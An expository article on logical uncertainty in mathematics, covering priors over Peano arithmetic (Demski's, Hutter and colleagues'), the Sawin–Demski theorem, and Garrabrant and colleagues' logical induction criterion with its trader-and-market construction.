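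The proof first shows that T almost certainly appears among 2ⁿ random programs once n is large, because T has finite length, and that 2ⁿ steps are enough for it to print its nth theorem. It then shows that T's output is almost certainly accepted. T prints only theorems, so the process can reject its output only if an earlier program has contributed something inconsistent with the axioms. For a large enough N, T almost certainly appears among the first N draws. These draws can combine in only finitely many ways, and each inconsistent combination has a finite proof of its inconsistency. On all sufficiently late days, the approximation therefore finds these proofs in time and accepts T's output, with probability as close to 1 as we like.

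The same proof does not work for the original prior, where the draws are sentences. One could imitate T with the sentence "every sentence that T prints is true", but an earlier draw may have produced "T prints at least one false sentence". PA may be unable to refute this earlier sentence even though it proves each of T's outputs separately, and the process would then permanently reject the sentence that imitates T. When the draws are programs, an earlier draw can rule out T only by contradicting particular sentences that T prints.

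Garrabrant and colleagues prove a wider property, which they call inductive coherence. If a program quickly lists groups of sentences, and PA proves that exactly one sentence in each group is true, then the probabilities in the nth group must add up to approximately 1 by day n. If a program quickly lists pairs of provably equivalent sentences, the two sentences in the nth pair must have approximately equal probabilities by day n, even if the proofs of equivalence are far too long to find.

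### Learning frequencies

A reasoner who cannot find an exact pattern may still be able to use a frequency. *Scientific Induction in Probabilistic Mathematics* (Hahn, 2013), written at a workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a failure that the computer scientist Paul Christiano noticed in Demski's original prior.

If the axioms imply nothing about a predicate φ, and we condition on the sentence "exactly 90% of φ(1), φ(2), …, φ(10¹⁰⁰) are true", a sensible reasoner would give each instance a probability of about 0.9. But Demski's process is as likely to draw an instance as its negation, so it settles roughly the first 2 × 10⁹⁹ instances by fair coin flips. By then 10⁹⁹ of them are false, which is all the condition allows, so the rest must be true. Because short sentences come up first, an instance whose number has a short description stays near 0.5, even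 if it has no logical connection to anything else. If instances came up in a uniformly random order, each would have a 0.9 chance of being true.

According to Hahn, the prior assigns extremely high probability to short sentences being exceptions to broad statistical trends. Workshop participants discussed several fixes, including a prior that maximises a quantity similar to entropy, but none was ready as a full proposal.

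The modified prior faced a related objection about data from outside mathematics. Let P(n) mean that the nth flip of a biased coin came up heads, where the coin lands heads 30% of the time. PA's axioms do not constrain P. After the reasoner has seen 100 flips, we would like her probability of heads on the next flip to be close to 0.3.

Some programs guess every flip, and the best of them guess heads 30% of the time. Even their guesses match a typical sequence of 100 flips with a probability of only about 3 × 10⁻²⁷, and each further flip reduces this. Other programs print nothing about the first 100 flips and then guess flip 101. They only have to specify the number 101, which reduces their weight by a factor of about 10,000. These programs would soon outweigh the ones that have learned the frequency, even though the observed flips do not test them.

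This was only a proof sketch, and its author acknowledged that it did not establish what happens with programs that guess some but not all of the earlier flips. A follow-up, *Modified Demski Prior Problem*, then withdrew the main claim, stating that the argument "does not work as stated". The argument makes sense if the reasoner adds each observed flip to her axioms and restarts the process. If she instead conditions on the flips in the usual Bayesian way, a program gains no advantage by skipping the first 100 flips, because later draws have to fill them in and must also match the data.

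According to the follow-up, the objection also arose from thinking about sequences that follow from the axioms but have no usable pattern, as may be true of the digits of π. Proving such a digit gives a coherent reasoner nothing new to condition on, so the Bayesian reply does not directly apply. Garrabrant and colleagues see no reason to expect inductive coherence to lead to a probability of 1/10 for a late digit of π. They consider a sequence of computations that output 1 on a tenth of their inputs, where no polynomial-time method predicts better than the constant guess 1/10. A good reasoner should settle on 1/10 until she can run the computations, but inductive coherence does not require this.

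### Confirming generalisations

Many people would also expect a reasoner who sees more and more instances of a generalisation, and no exceptions, to become almost certain of it. That depends on whether her probabilities satisfy the Gaifman condition, which sets the probability of a generalisation equal to the limit of the probabilities of longer and longer conjunctions of its instances.

Let u be the probability of the generalisation, and let cₙ be the probability that its first n instances are all true. The generalisation implies its instances, so after conditioning on them its probability is u/cₙ. As n grows, cₙ falls towards a limit c that is at least u, and the reasoner's confidence rises towards u/c. Her confidence approaches 1 exactly when c = u > 0. For example, if u = 0.1 and c = 0.2, she will never be more than 50% sure, however many instances she sees.

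Hutter and colleagues prove this equivalence. A prior must therefore satisfy the Gaifman condition for a generalisation and give it a nonzero initial probability, since evidence cannot raise a probability of zero.

Demski acknowledges that his prior lacks this property. To see why, let P again be a predicate that PA's axioms leave open, and let E be the sentence "P holds for exactly those numbers that do not encode a PA proof of 0 = 1, and some number does encode one". E is consistent with PA because PA cannot prove its own consistency. PA proves of each particular number that it does not encode such a proof, so E implies every instance P(0), P(1), P(2) and so on. But E also implies that P fails for some number.

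Demski's prior gives every consistent sentence positive probability, so E has some positive probability e. Every completion that contains E also contains every instance of "for all x, P(x)", so c is at least u + e. The reasoner's confidence in the generalisation therefore never exceeds u/(u + e), which is less than 1. The modified prior also gives E positive probability, so it fails in the same way.

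No coherent prior over PA can satisfy the Gaifman condition and give positive probability to every sentence consistent with PA. The negation of Con(PA) is consistent with PA, but the Gaifman condition forces Con(PA) to have probability 1, so its negation has probability 0.

### The prior of Hutter and colleagues

Hutter and colleagues resolve the conflict by weakening the requirement, so that the prior need only give positive probability to sentences that are true in some *separating* model. Roughly, a model is separating if every generalisation that fails in it fails for some object that the language can name. In arithmetic the names are the numerals 0, 1, 2 and so on. A model where Con(PA) is false cannot be separating, because the counterexample to Con(PA) would have to be an object that no numeral names.

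They prove that a prior with both properties exists, and that these are the priors that can confirm every generalisation with a separating model. They obtain probabilities on sentences by first assigning weights to models. A simple construction along these lines is:

1. List the sentences that are true in at least one separating model of the axioms.
2. For each sentence on the list, choose one such model.
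3. Give the first chosen model weight 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8, and so on.
4. Let P(X) be the total weight of the models in which X is true.

The nth sentence on the list has probability at least 2⁻ⁿ, because it is true in the nth model. The Gaifman condition holds because in each chosen model a generalisation is true exactly when all its named instances are. As we add instances to a conjunction, the models that satisfy it narrow down to those where the generalisation is true, so their total weight converges to the generalisation's probability.

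A reasoner with this prior can learn about the coin. If the coin always comes up heads, her probability for "every flip comes up heads" approaches 1. She can assign the flips any pattern in advance, because the axioms don't determine P.

In the language of arithmetic alone, however, a coherent P that satisfies the Gaifman condition gives every true sentence probability 1 and every false sentence probability 0, so she has nothing left to learn. The proof is by induction on the complexity of sentences. PA proves every true equation between particular numbers and refutes every false one, so P gives the true ones probability 1 and the false ones 0. "And", "or" and "not" preserve this agreement with the truth. If every instance of a generalisation is true, each finite conjunction of instances has probability 1, and by the Gaifman condition so does the generalisation. If some instance is false,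 that instance has probability 0, and so does the generalisation, because it implies the instance.

A reasoner with this prior would know every arithmetical truth, including those that PA cannot prove. Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic defines arithmetical truth. A halting oracle is therefore not enough to compute this prior. An oracle that solves the halting problem for programs with a halting oracle is not enough either, and neither is any oracle obtained by repeating this step finitely many times.

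### The Sawin–Demski theorem

We could ask a reasoner to learn much less than all arithmetical truth. A universal sentence, or Π₁ sentence, has the form "for every x, x has property F", where a program can check whether any given number has F. Con(PA) is one, and so is the claim that every even number above 2 is a sum of two primes. A single counterexample would refute such a sentence, so it seems reasonable to want the reasoner to become certain of every universal sentence that has none.

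The next level of complexity, Π₂, consists of sentences of the form "for every x there is a y such that x and y have property F", where F is again checkable. An example is the claim that there are infinitely many twin primes, which says that for every x there is a y above x such that y and y + 2 are both prime. No finite search can refute this claim, because however many values of y fail, a larger one might still work.

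Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved in July 2013 that if a computable reasoner comes to believe all true universal sentences, and its beliefs satisfy some plausible coherence properties, it must give arbitrarily low limiting probabilities to some short true Π₂ sentences. Their result was published in MIRI's *New report* (2014).

Let Pₙ(φ) be the probability that the reasoner computes for the sentence φ on day n. Gödel's method of self-reference gives a sentence Z that PA proves equivalent to "for every day m there is a later day n with Pₙ(Z) below 1/1000". Z is a Π₂ sentence, because a program can compute Pₙ(Z) for each n.

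Suppose Z is false. Then Pₙ(Z) is at least 1/1000 from some day m onward. The claim that it stays there is a true universal sentence, so the reasoner comes to believe it. Since this sentence refutes Z, coherence in the limit requires Pₙ(Z) to approach 0. This contradicts the lower bound of 1/1000, so Z is true. Therefore Pₙ(Z) falls below 1/1000 infinitely often, and if it converges, its limit is at most 1/1000. Replacing 1/1000 with a much smaller number makes Z only slightly longer.

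In this argument the reasoner's probability for Z might never converge. If we also require that her probabilities for all sentences converge to a fully coherent P, no such reasoner exists. With a halting oracle, the program D from the impossibility proof can find a day after which any given sentence's probability moves by no more than 1/8, because the oracle determines whether a search for a larger movement ever stops. So D can estimate P("D returns true") and return the opposite answer.

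Whatever D returns, PA proves the correct statement about its output from finitely many facts about which programs stop and which run forever. The facts about stopping are theorems of PA, and those about running forever are true universal sentences, which have probability 1 by assumption. P therefore assigns probability 1 to the correct statement about D's output, and D contradicts P.

Every coherent prior that is computable in the limit therefore gives some true universal sentence a probability below 1. This applies to Demski's prior, the modified version and the limiting prices of a logical inductor. It also explains why no algorithm can approximate the prior of Hutter and colleagues in arithmetic, where the Gaifman condition gives every true universal sentence probability 1.

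A reasoner who has to compute her beliefs seems better off keeping some doubt about true generalisations. Demski's prior gives every consistent sentence a positive probability, which later evidence can raise. A probability of zero would stay at zero under conditioning, even if the sentence were true.

### The test sentences

With the axiom "A or B" and four equally likely draws, Demski's prior gives A and B 5/8 each. The modified prior also treats them alike if programs that print A are as common as programs that print B. The construction with weighted models may not treat them alike, because the probabilities depend on which models we choose. If A and B are the first two sentences on the list and we choose the "both true" model for each, that model gets at least 1/2 + 1/4 of the weight, so A and B both get at least 3/4. If we choose "only A true" for the first sentence instead, B gets at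 most 1/2. Hutter and colleagues' two conditions allow either choice.

For the very late digit of π, both priors give "the digit is a 7" the correct probability, 0 or 1. A bounded reasoner that can't yet calculate the digit can use the approximation to Demski's prior instead. Suppose the approximation's proof search has found that the digit has exactly one of the ten possible values. Each of the ten claims would then get probability 1/10 if all the claims and their negations were equally likely to be drawn. Whether they are equally likely depends on the notation. PA's basic language writes 7 as seven successor symbols followed by 0, so sentences about small digits are shorter and are drawn more often.

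For example, with only three possible values, each gets probability 1/3 if all claims and negations are equally likely to be drawn. If claims about 0 and their negations are drawn twice as often as the others, 0 gets 3/8 and the other two values get 5/16 each. The more often a claim and its negation are drawn, the closer the claim's probability moves to 1/2, as in Hahn's example. The modified prior does ensure that the ten probabilities for the 10ⁿth digit add up to approximately 1 by day n, for large enough n, but how they divide that total is still open.

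The prior of Hutter and colleagues gives Con(PA) probability 1 without any evidence. Demski's prior gives it a probability strictly between 0 and 1, which depends on the grammar and need not be close to 1. Checking that particular numbers do not encode a proof of 0 = 1 does not raise this probability, because a reasoner with Demski's prior is already certain of each of these facts. Every sentence consistent with PA has positive probability, so she can become certain of Con(PA) only by conditioning on something that, together with PA, implies it.

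## The logical induction criterion

The modified version of Demski's prior learns exact patterns among theorems, but it is not guaranteed to settle on 1/10 for digits it cannot predict. According to MIRI's 2016 announcement *New paper*, the institute's researchers also had simple algorithms for learning such frequencies, but these seemed incompatible with the ones for exact patterns. Garrabrant developed logical induction while trying to combine both abilities in one method. Its central idea is a test that treats a whole sequence of probabilities as prices and requires that no efficient betting strategy can make unlimited money at limited risk.

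### Dutch books and possible worlds

The test weakens the classical Dutch book argument, which rules out beliefs that would lead someone to accept bets that together lose her money whatever happens. Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, makes explicit that this argument depends on which outcomes count as possible. Let W be the set of possible worlds, where a world makes each sentence true or false. By a theorem of de Finetti's, a person's degrees of belief avoid every Dutch book over W exactly when they are a weighted mixture of worlds in W. If the worlds are the completions of PA, these mixtures are the coherent assignments, which no algorithm can compute.

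A reasoner who believes PA can fall victim to a Dutch book just because she hasn't done a calculation. Suppose she would pay 10 cents for a ticket on "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7", and the digit is something else. The ticket is worthless in every completion of PA. Garrabrant and colleagues credit the philosopher Ellery Eells with observing that a bookie needs to know only one logical fact that his customer doesn't.

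The same problem arises in another argument for the laws of probability, which uses accuracy instead of money. The argument, which Pettigrew attributes to James Joyce, is that for any incoherent set of beliefs there is an alternative that is more accurate in every world. This also depends on which worlds are on the list.

Pettigrew develops a remedy of Hacking's, which counts a world as possible until the person has ruled it out. Suppose she has beliefs about A, B and a third sentence C, which is in fact "A or B", but she hasn't yet noticed this. All eight combinations of truth values are possible for her, and she can hold any degrees of belief without facing a Dutch book, even a lower one for C than for A. Once she notices that C is "A or B", four worlds remain. Her degree of belief in C must then be at least as high as her degree of belief in either A or B, but no higher than the sum of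 the two. If she also learns that A and B can't both be true, three worlds remain, and her degree of belief in C must equal the sum.

This allows a reasoner to be ignorant, but it also allows her to repeat the same mistake forever. Suppose she gives "the next digit of π is a 7" probability 0.99, computes the digit, corrects herself, and then does the same for every later digit. No bet against her is certain to win when she makes it, because she hasn't yet ruled out a 7. But if only about one digit in ten is a 7, anyone who keeps selling her 99-cent tickets that pay $1 if the next digit is a 7 will get rich. Under the logical induction criterion, this long-run loss counts against her.

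### Prices and proofs

Logical induction divides time into days. On day n the reasoner sets a price Pₙ(X), a rational number from 0 to 1, for every sentence X. At that price she must sell shares in X to anyone who wants them and buy shares from anyone who offers them. A share in X is worth one dollar if X is true and nothing if X is false. A market is a computable sequence of such price lists, P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on.

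Garrabrant and colleagues want the reasoner to write down her prices, to separate what she already believes from what she could work out. Most people know that "1 + 1 is even", but they have to count the ones to tell whether a long sum of ones is even.

In the markets that Garrabrant and colleagues construct, the reasoner writes down only finitely many prices a day, and every other sentence has price 0. So each day there are sentences X for which both X and "not X" cost nothing, and a trader who found such a pair could buy both and be sure of a dollar. The reasoner can still satisfy the logical induction criterion as long as no efficient trader can keep finding such pairs.

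The proofs come from a deductive process, a program that outputs a finite list Lₙ of sentences on each day n and never withdraws any of them. In the standard example, Lₙ contains every theorem of PA with a proof of at most n characters. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the process to a community of mathematicians who submit machine-checked proofs to a database.

A world is plausible on day n if it is propositionally consistent and makes every sentence in Lₙ true. Such a world need not be a completion of PA. Each new theorem can only remove plausible worlds, and if the process eventually lists all theorems of PA, the worlds that remain plausible on every day are exactly the completions of PA. This is Hacking's shrinking list of possibilities, except that a proof search rules them out.

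### Traders

A trader is a sequence of trading strategies, one for each day. We can think of it as a program that each day outputs a formula for every sentence it trades. The formula gives the number of shares to buy as a function of all prices up to and including that day's, and a negative number means a sale. It may combine prices and rational numbers by addition, multiplication, taking the larger of two quantities, and dividing 1 by the larger of 1 and some quantity. These operations are continuous, so a tiny change in prices never makes the size of an order jump.

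For example, a trader might buy Pₙ(not not X) − Pₙ(X) shares of X and sell the same number of shares of "not not X". If "not not X" costs 10 cents more than X, the trader buys a tenth of a share of X, sells a tenth of a share of "not not X", and gains one cent. The two sentences have the same truth value in every plausible world, so the payouts cancel and the trader keeps the cent in all of them. If X costs more, the quantities are negative, so the trader sells X and buys "not not X".

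This trader doesn't need to estimate how likely X is or interpret what X means. Garrabrant and colleagues regard this as a key difference from standard ways of combining expert advice, where every expert must make predictions. A trader in logical induction can instead contribute just one piece of logical knowledge.

### Net worth and exploitation

A trader's net worth depends on which sentences are true. In a particular world, it is the cash the trader has received minus the cash it has spent, plus a dollar for each share it has bought in a sentence that is true in that world, minus a dollar for each share it has sold in such a sentence. The trader's plausible net worths on day n are its net worths in all the worlds that are plausible on that day.

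Garrabrant and colleagues describe a trader with a basic grasp of arithmetic who buys four shares of "1 + 1 = 2" at 90 cents, sells three shares of "1 + 1 ≠ 2" at 5 cents, and sells one share of Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above 2 is a sum of two primes) at 98 cents. The order costs $2.47. The trader's net worth is as follows:

| World | Value of the shares (dollars) | Net worth (dollars) |
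|---|---|---|
| "1 + 1 = 2" true, Goldbach true | 4 − 1 = 3 | 0.53 |
| "1 + 1 = 2" true, Goldbach false | 4 | 1.53 |
| "1 + 1 = 2" false, Goldbach true | −3 − 1 = −4 | −6.47 |
| "1 + 1 = 2" false, Goldbach false | −3 | −5.47 |

Until the deductive process lists "1 + 1 = 2", all four rows are plausible and the trader may be deep in debt. Afterwards, only the top two rows remain plausible, and the trader has gained at least 53 cents, even if Goldbach's conjecture is never proved or disproved.

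A trader exploits the market if its plausible net worths, taken over all days together, are bounded below but not above. In symbols, write W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) for the trader's net worth in world W after its first n days of trading. The trader exploits the market if the set

{ W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) : n = 1, 2, 3, … and W is plausible on day n }

has a lower bound but no upper bound. The lower bound can be any finite number, so a trader that is a million dollars down for a century may still exploit the market.

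A trader can exploit the market without a guaranteed gain, whereas a Dutch book guarantees one. Suppose PA neither proves nor refutes X, and the price of X is 1/2 on day 1, 1/4 on day 2, 1/8 on day 3 and so on. A trader that buys one share a day spends less than a dollar in total, so it loses less than a dollar in plausible worlds where X is false. In plausible worlds where X is true, its net worth grows without limit, so it exploits the market. If the price stayed at 1/2, the same purchases would risk unlimited losses and would not count as exploitation.

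### The criterion

A market satisfies the logical induction criterion, relative to a given deductive process, if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. Such a market is called a logical inductor. A trader is efficiently computable if a program can output its formulas for day n in time bounded by a fixed power of n.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that every deductive process has a computable logical inductor. They construct it by choosing each day's prices to balance the traders' orders. PA therefore has a logical inductor, as does any other theory whose axioms a program can list.

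*Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (2025) interprets the result as a precise version of the efficient market hypothesis, the claim that prices already reflect the available information, so nobody can systematically beat the market. In a logical inductor, the available information is whatever a polynomial-time program can extract from the proofs and the price history.

Garrabrant and colleagues also list seventeen properties people have wanted in a reasoner who is uncertain about logic. They built only two of these into their market, computability and resistance to exploitation, and proved that ten more follow. They take this as evidence that the criterion captures part of good reasoning, much as the Dutch book argument supports the ordinary laws of probability. They concede that some of these properties hold only in the limit or with errors that shrink slowly.

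### Two markets that fail

Consider a market where "1 + 1 = 2" costs 50 cents every day, and a trader who buys one share a day. Let t be the first day on which the deductive process lists the sentence. Before day t, some plausible worlds make it false, and in those worlds the trader has lost 50 cents on each purchase. If t is 1,000, the worst case comes on day 999, with a loss of 499.50 dollars. From day 1,000 on, every share is worth a dollar in every plausible world. The trader is then 500 dollars ahead and gains another 50 cents every day, so it exploits the market. It doesn't need to know t in advance, because any finite t gives a finite lower bound. (For the same reason, the criterion cannot fault the prices on any single day.)

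To resist this trader, the reasoner has to raise the price towards one dollar quickly enough to keep the trader's total gains bounded. After day t, the trader gains the difference between the price and a dollar on each purchase. If the differences are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, these gains add up to at most one dollar. If they are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the price still approaches a dollar, but the gains grow without limit and the trader exploits the market.

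The second example uses two sentences A and B such that PA proves "A or B" but neither A nor B. A trader buys ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten shares of B at 30 cents, for a total of 5 dollars. While a world with both sentences false remains plausible, the trader could lose all of it. Once the deductive process lists "A or B", at least one of the two is true in every plausible world, so the shares are worth at least 10 dollars and the trader has gained at least 5. If the trader can keep buying at these prices, it exploits the market.

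Neither A nor B is ever proved, so the trader would never be paid for its shares in them if shares paid out only when the deductive process listed their sentence. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore measure a trader's wealth by the value of its shares in plausible worlds, which lets it profit from inconsistent prices even when the individual sentences are independent. The same strategy works whenever the prices of A and B add up to less than a dollar by some fixed margin day after day. But the criterion alone doesn't determine whether the prices should be 2/3 each, 5/8 each, or divided less evenly.

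### Why orders must be continuous

If a trader's orders could change discontinuously with price, no market would satisfy the criterion. For each day n, Gödel's method of self-reference gives a sentence Uₙ that is true exactly when its own price on day n is below 50 cents. Suppose a trader buys one share of Uₙ on day n if the price is below 50 cents and sells one share otherwise. If the price is 30 cents, Uₙ is true and the trader gains 70 cents. If the price is 60 cents, Uₙ is false and the trader gains 60 cents. Whatever prices the reasoner sets, the trader gains at least 50 cents on each Uₙ.

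The trader limits its risk by waiting after each trade until the deductive process has settled the sentence. This eventually happens because Uₙ concerns the result of a finite calculation, so PA proves or refutes it. While a trade is open, the trader can be at most 50 cents worse off than before. Its net worth therefore never falls below −50 cents and grows without limit as the trades settle, so this trader would exploit every market.

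A trader with continuous orders has to change gradually from buying to selling. For example, it may buy one share at 49 cents or less, sell one at 51 cents or more, and reduce its order steadily in between, so that it trades nothing at exactly 50 cents. Uₙ is false at that price, but the trader makes no money from this. In general, if such a trader buys at one price and sells at another, it does neither at some price in between. The reasoner can use such prices to protect herself, and a logical inductor's prices for these sentences approach 50 cents.

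Garrabrant and colleagues interpret continuity as a limit on how precisely traders can see the prices: a small enough shift makes no practical difference to what they do. They also suggest alternatives. For instance, one could hide the prices from the traders and let them draw random truth values for each sentence according to its probability. (Reflective oracles rely on randomness too.)

### Why polynomial time

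Continuity does not protect a market against a trader with enough time to run the market's own program. Such a trader can calculate the price of Uₙ before placing its order, and so determine whether Uₙ is true. It then buys or sells exactly one share, using a constant formula that does not mention prices. A constant is continuous, so the order is allowed, and the trader gains at least 50 cents each time, as before. Therefore no computable market can withstand all computable traders. A logical inductor over PA must also take more than polynomial time to compute, since otherwise a polynomial-time trader could use the same strategy.

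Traders must be limited so that they can't outcompute the market, but the limit doesn't have to be polynomial time. Garrabrant and colleagues chose polynomial time because it has convenient closure properties. For example, running two polynomial-time programs one after the other still takes polynomial time. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), the short version of their work, states that the choice is not crucial to the definition.

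If we admit only traders that run in linear time, or in time proportional to n², we get a weaker criterion. A market can then require less computation, but it may miss patterns that a slower trader would have found, and some of the theorems about logical inductors no longer apply. The construction needs only a way to list the permitted traders and a way to list the proofs.

One can also limit how many claims a trader may combine in a bet. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026), which tests the consistency of language models' answers, sets the limit at k logically related claims. For a fixed k, a program can check in polynomial time whether any such bet guarantees a profit above a given threshold. Checking full coherence is NP-complete even for finitely many claims, so no polynomial-time method is known. But the limited test detects only guaranteed profits from beliefs held at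 one time, so it doesn't penalize a reasoner for repeating an avoidable mistake.

### Where consistency enters

The criterion uses consistency only to define the plausible worlds. A trader's plausible net worths on day n depend on which combinations of truth values for the sentences it has traded are propositionally consistent with the finite list Lₙ. This is decidable, so we don't need to determine whether a sentence is consistent with PA. Lindenbaum's recipe and Demski's original prior do require this, and they use a halting oracle for it.

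A trader can still profit from a contradiction that the propositional test misses. Suppose a share of Goldbach's conjecture costs 98 cents and a share of "100 is not a sum of two primes" costs 30 cents. The two cannot both be true, so a trader sells one share of each, for a total of $1.28, before the deductive process has confirmed the contradiction. At that point a world where both are true is still plausible, and in that world the trader owes $2 and has lost 72 cents. Once the deductive process lists "if Goldbach's conjecture is true, then 100 is a sum of two primes", that world is no longer plausible. The trader then owes at most $1 and has gained at least 28 cents.

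The definition assumes the rules for "and", "or", "not" and "if". *Market Logic I* points out that logical induction leads to approximately classical probabilities only because it assumes classical logic, by letting traders bet on every combination of sentences that these words can form. Everything else about arithmetic has to come from the deductive process. Garrabrant and colleagues note that if we number the basic sentences, their algorithm receives only a series of statements such as "number 92305 or number 19666 is true". The numbers could just as well stand for the pixels of a webcam image, and the market would then learn to predict the image.

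The existence theorem doesn't require the theory to be consistent. If PA were inconsistent, the deductive process would eventually produce a list that no propositionally consistent world can satisfy. From then on, there would be no plausible worlds. Each trader's plausible net worths would therefore come from only finitely many days and be bounded above, so every market would count as a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore assume that the theory is consistent when they prove what a logical inductor learns.

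## How a logical inductor is built

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that every deductive process has a logical inductor by giving an algorithm that constructs one from three subroutines. The market maker takes one trader and finds prices at which that trader can gain almost nothing. The budgeter scales down a trader's orders so that the trader can't lose more than a set amount. The trading firm uses the budgeter to limit the losses of all polynomial-time traders, then adds these traders together to form a single large trader. Each day the market maker sets prices against the trading firm, and these are the logical inductor's prices.

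The market maker chooses the day's prices by looking at a trader's orders, even though those orders depend on the prices. It can do this because it can use the trader's formulas to calculate what the trader would order at any prices before committing to any.

### Prices for one sentence

Suppose two traders deal only in a sentence X, whose price is p. The bull orders 3(0.8 − p) shares, so it buys when the price is below 0.8 and sells when it is above. The bear orders 0.2 − p shares. Their combined order is 2.6 − 4p, which is zero at p = 0.65. This price is the average of 0.8 and 0.2 with weights 3 and 1, because the bull's order changes three times as much with the price as the bear's does.

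At 65 cents the bull buys 0.45 shares and the bear sells 0.45, so the market maker ends the day with no shares and no debts. The bull gains about 16 cents from the bear if X is true, and the bear gains about 29 cents from the bull if X is false. A single trader combining both strategies would gain nothing in either case.

Some orders are not zero at any price. For example, a trader may buy one share of X every day, whatever the price. The market maker then sets the price to $1, and the trader cannot gain because a share is never worth more than that. If a trader sells whatever the price, the market maker sets the price to $0.

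A single rule covers all these cases. Let d(p) be the number of shares the trader orders at price p. The price-adjustment map sends p to p + d(p), but replaces results above 1 with 1 and results below 0 with 0. A fixed point of the map is a price that it leaves unchanged. At a fixed point, the trader orders nothing, buys at a price of 1, or sells at a price of 0, so it cannot gain.

In *Logical inductor construction*, reading notes on the proof, IssaRice explains where the map comes from. The market maker could start with a tentative price, raise it a little if the trader would buy, and lower it a little if the trader would sell. If the steps were all the same size, the price might jump back and forth around the right value forever. It is better to take larger steps for larger orders, and the simplest way to do this is to add the order to the price.

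Even so, applying the map repeatedly need not lead to a fixed point. For the bull and the bear, the map sends p to 2.6 − 3p. Starting from 0.6, the price goes to 0.8, then to 0.2, and then alternates between 1 and 0. The map has a fixed point at 0.65, but the market maker has to find it another way.

If the trader's order is continuous, the map has a fixed point, because the graph of a continuous map from the interval [0, 1] to itself must meet the diagonal. A discontinuous order may leave no fixed point. For example, if the trader buys one share below 50 cents and sells one otherwise, the map sends every price below 50 cents to 1 and every other price to 0, so no price is fixed.

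### Many sentences at once

A trader's order for one sentence may depend on the prices of others, so the market maker can't set the prices one at a time. If the trader deals in k sentences, their prices form a point V in a k-dimensional cube with sides from 0 to 1. Let t(X, V) be the number of shares of X that the trader orders at prices V. The map changes all k prices together:

new price of X = max(0, min(1, V(X) + t(X, V))).

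The map adds share numbers to prices, which Garrabrant and colleagues remark is odd. It is continuous because the orders are, and it sends the cube to itself, so it has a fixed point by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem.

In a world W, let W(X) be 1 if X is true and 0 if X is false. The trader's gain from the day's order is the sum, over all sentences X that it trades, of

t(X, V) × (W(X) − V(X)).

At a fixed point, no term in this sum is positive. If the trader buys X, then V(X) = 1, so W(X) − V(X) is zero or negative. If it sells X, then V(X) = 0, so W(X) − V(X) is zero or positive, but t(X, V) is negative. The trader therefore gains nothing, whatever the truth values of the sentences, even if they contradict each other, as when both X and "not X" are true.

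For example, let a and b be the prices of A and B, and suppose a trader buys max(0, 1 − a − b) shares of each. This is profitable when a + b < 1 if the theory has "A or B" as an axiom. In that case the trader buys both sentences, so a fixed point would need both prices to be 1, which contradicts a + b < 1. When a + b ≥ 1, the trader buys nothing. The fixed points are therefore exactly the prices with a + b ≥ 1, and coherence requires the same of P(A) and P(B). The market maker finds such prices without using the axiom, because the trader's formula already reflects it.

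*Market Logic I* uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, a generalisation of Brouwer's, in a related model. The market maker in this model can predict the traders' combined orders for the same day, but not for later days, and it sets prices so that it has no risk of loss.

### Searching for rational prices

Brouwer's theorem shows that a fixed point exists but doesn't show where it is, and its coordinates may be irrational. If a trader orders 1 − 2p² shares of X, for instance, the only fixed point is p = √½, or about 0.7071. The reasoner has to write down rational prices, so the market maker approximates the fixed point. On day n, it accepts any rational prices at which the trader's order gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars in every world.

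At a price of 70 cents, this trader buys 0.02 shares and gains 0.6 cents if X is true. That gain is within the limit through day 7, when the limit is about 0.8 cents, but exceeds the day 8 limit of about 0.4 cents. On day 10 the limit is about 0.1 cents, and a price of 70.7 cents is close enough because the trader then gains less than 0.01 cents.

Fletcher (2017), in *Existence Proof of Logical Inductor*, says the condition requires each share the trader buys to be worth more than 1 − 2⁻ⁿ. But the condition limits only the gain from the whole order. At 70.7 cents, well below a dollar, the trader still buys, but only about 0.0003 shares.

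Acceptable rational prices always exist. There are 2ᵏ ways to assign truth values to k sentences, and for each of them the trader's gain is a continuous function of the prices, so the largest of these gains is also continuous. At a fixed point the largest gain is at most 0, so it stays below 2⁻ⁿ throughout some small region around that point, and that region contains rational prices.

The market maker goes through all lists of k rational prices in a fixed order and takes the first acceptable one. It tests each candidate by evaluating the trader's formulas and checking all 2ᵏ assignments. The search must eventually succeed, but it can take an extremely long time. With only 20 sentences and prices in whole cents, there are more than 10⁴⁰ candidates.

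The daily limits 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to 1, so if the market maker sets the prices against the same trader every day, that trader's net worth never exceeds one dollar in any world. The trader therefore cannot exploit the market. This holds for every deductive process, because the market maker doesn't use one.

### Why traders need budgets

The market maker alone sets prices that don't depend on which sentences are true. If a trader bought one share of "1 + 1 = 3" every day, the market maker would charge a dollar per share forever. The trader would lose a dollar a day, but those losses would not affect the price.

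The market must also withstand all polynomial-time traders at once. Adding their orders together and giving the market maker the sum would not ensure this, because one trader's losses could offset another's gains. For example, if one trader gains a dollar a day and another loses a dollar a day, their combined gain is zero, so the market maker accepts the prices even though the first trader exploits the market.

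The budgeter solves both problems. It takes a trader T and a budget of b dollars, and on day n it works as follows.

1. Check whether T's net worth was −b or less on any earlier day, in any world that was plausible on that day. If so, order nothing.
2. Otherwise, for each world W that is plausible today, calculate the funds that T has left in W, which are b plus its net worth in W after yesterday's trading.
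3. Write a formula for the amount that T's order would lose in W today. This depends on today's prices, which the market maker has not yet set.
4. Multiply T's order by the smallest value, over all plausible worlds W, of 1/max(1, loss in W ÷ funds in W).

If T would gain in W, or lose no more than its funds there, W contributes a factor of 1. Otherwise W contributes the fraction of the order that T can afford there. IssaRice gives the example of a person who has 10 dollars and is told by Alice that her order will lose 30 dollars, and by Bob that it will lose 50. She doesn't know who is right, so she scales her order by 10/50. She loses 6 dollars if Alice is right and 10 if Bob is.

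The scaled order is still a permitted trading strategy, because the budgeter's formula uses only the operations permitted to traders. It therefore remains continuous in the day's prices, so the market maker can handle it.

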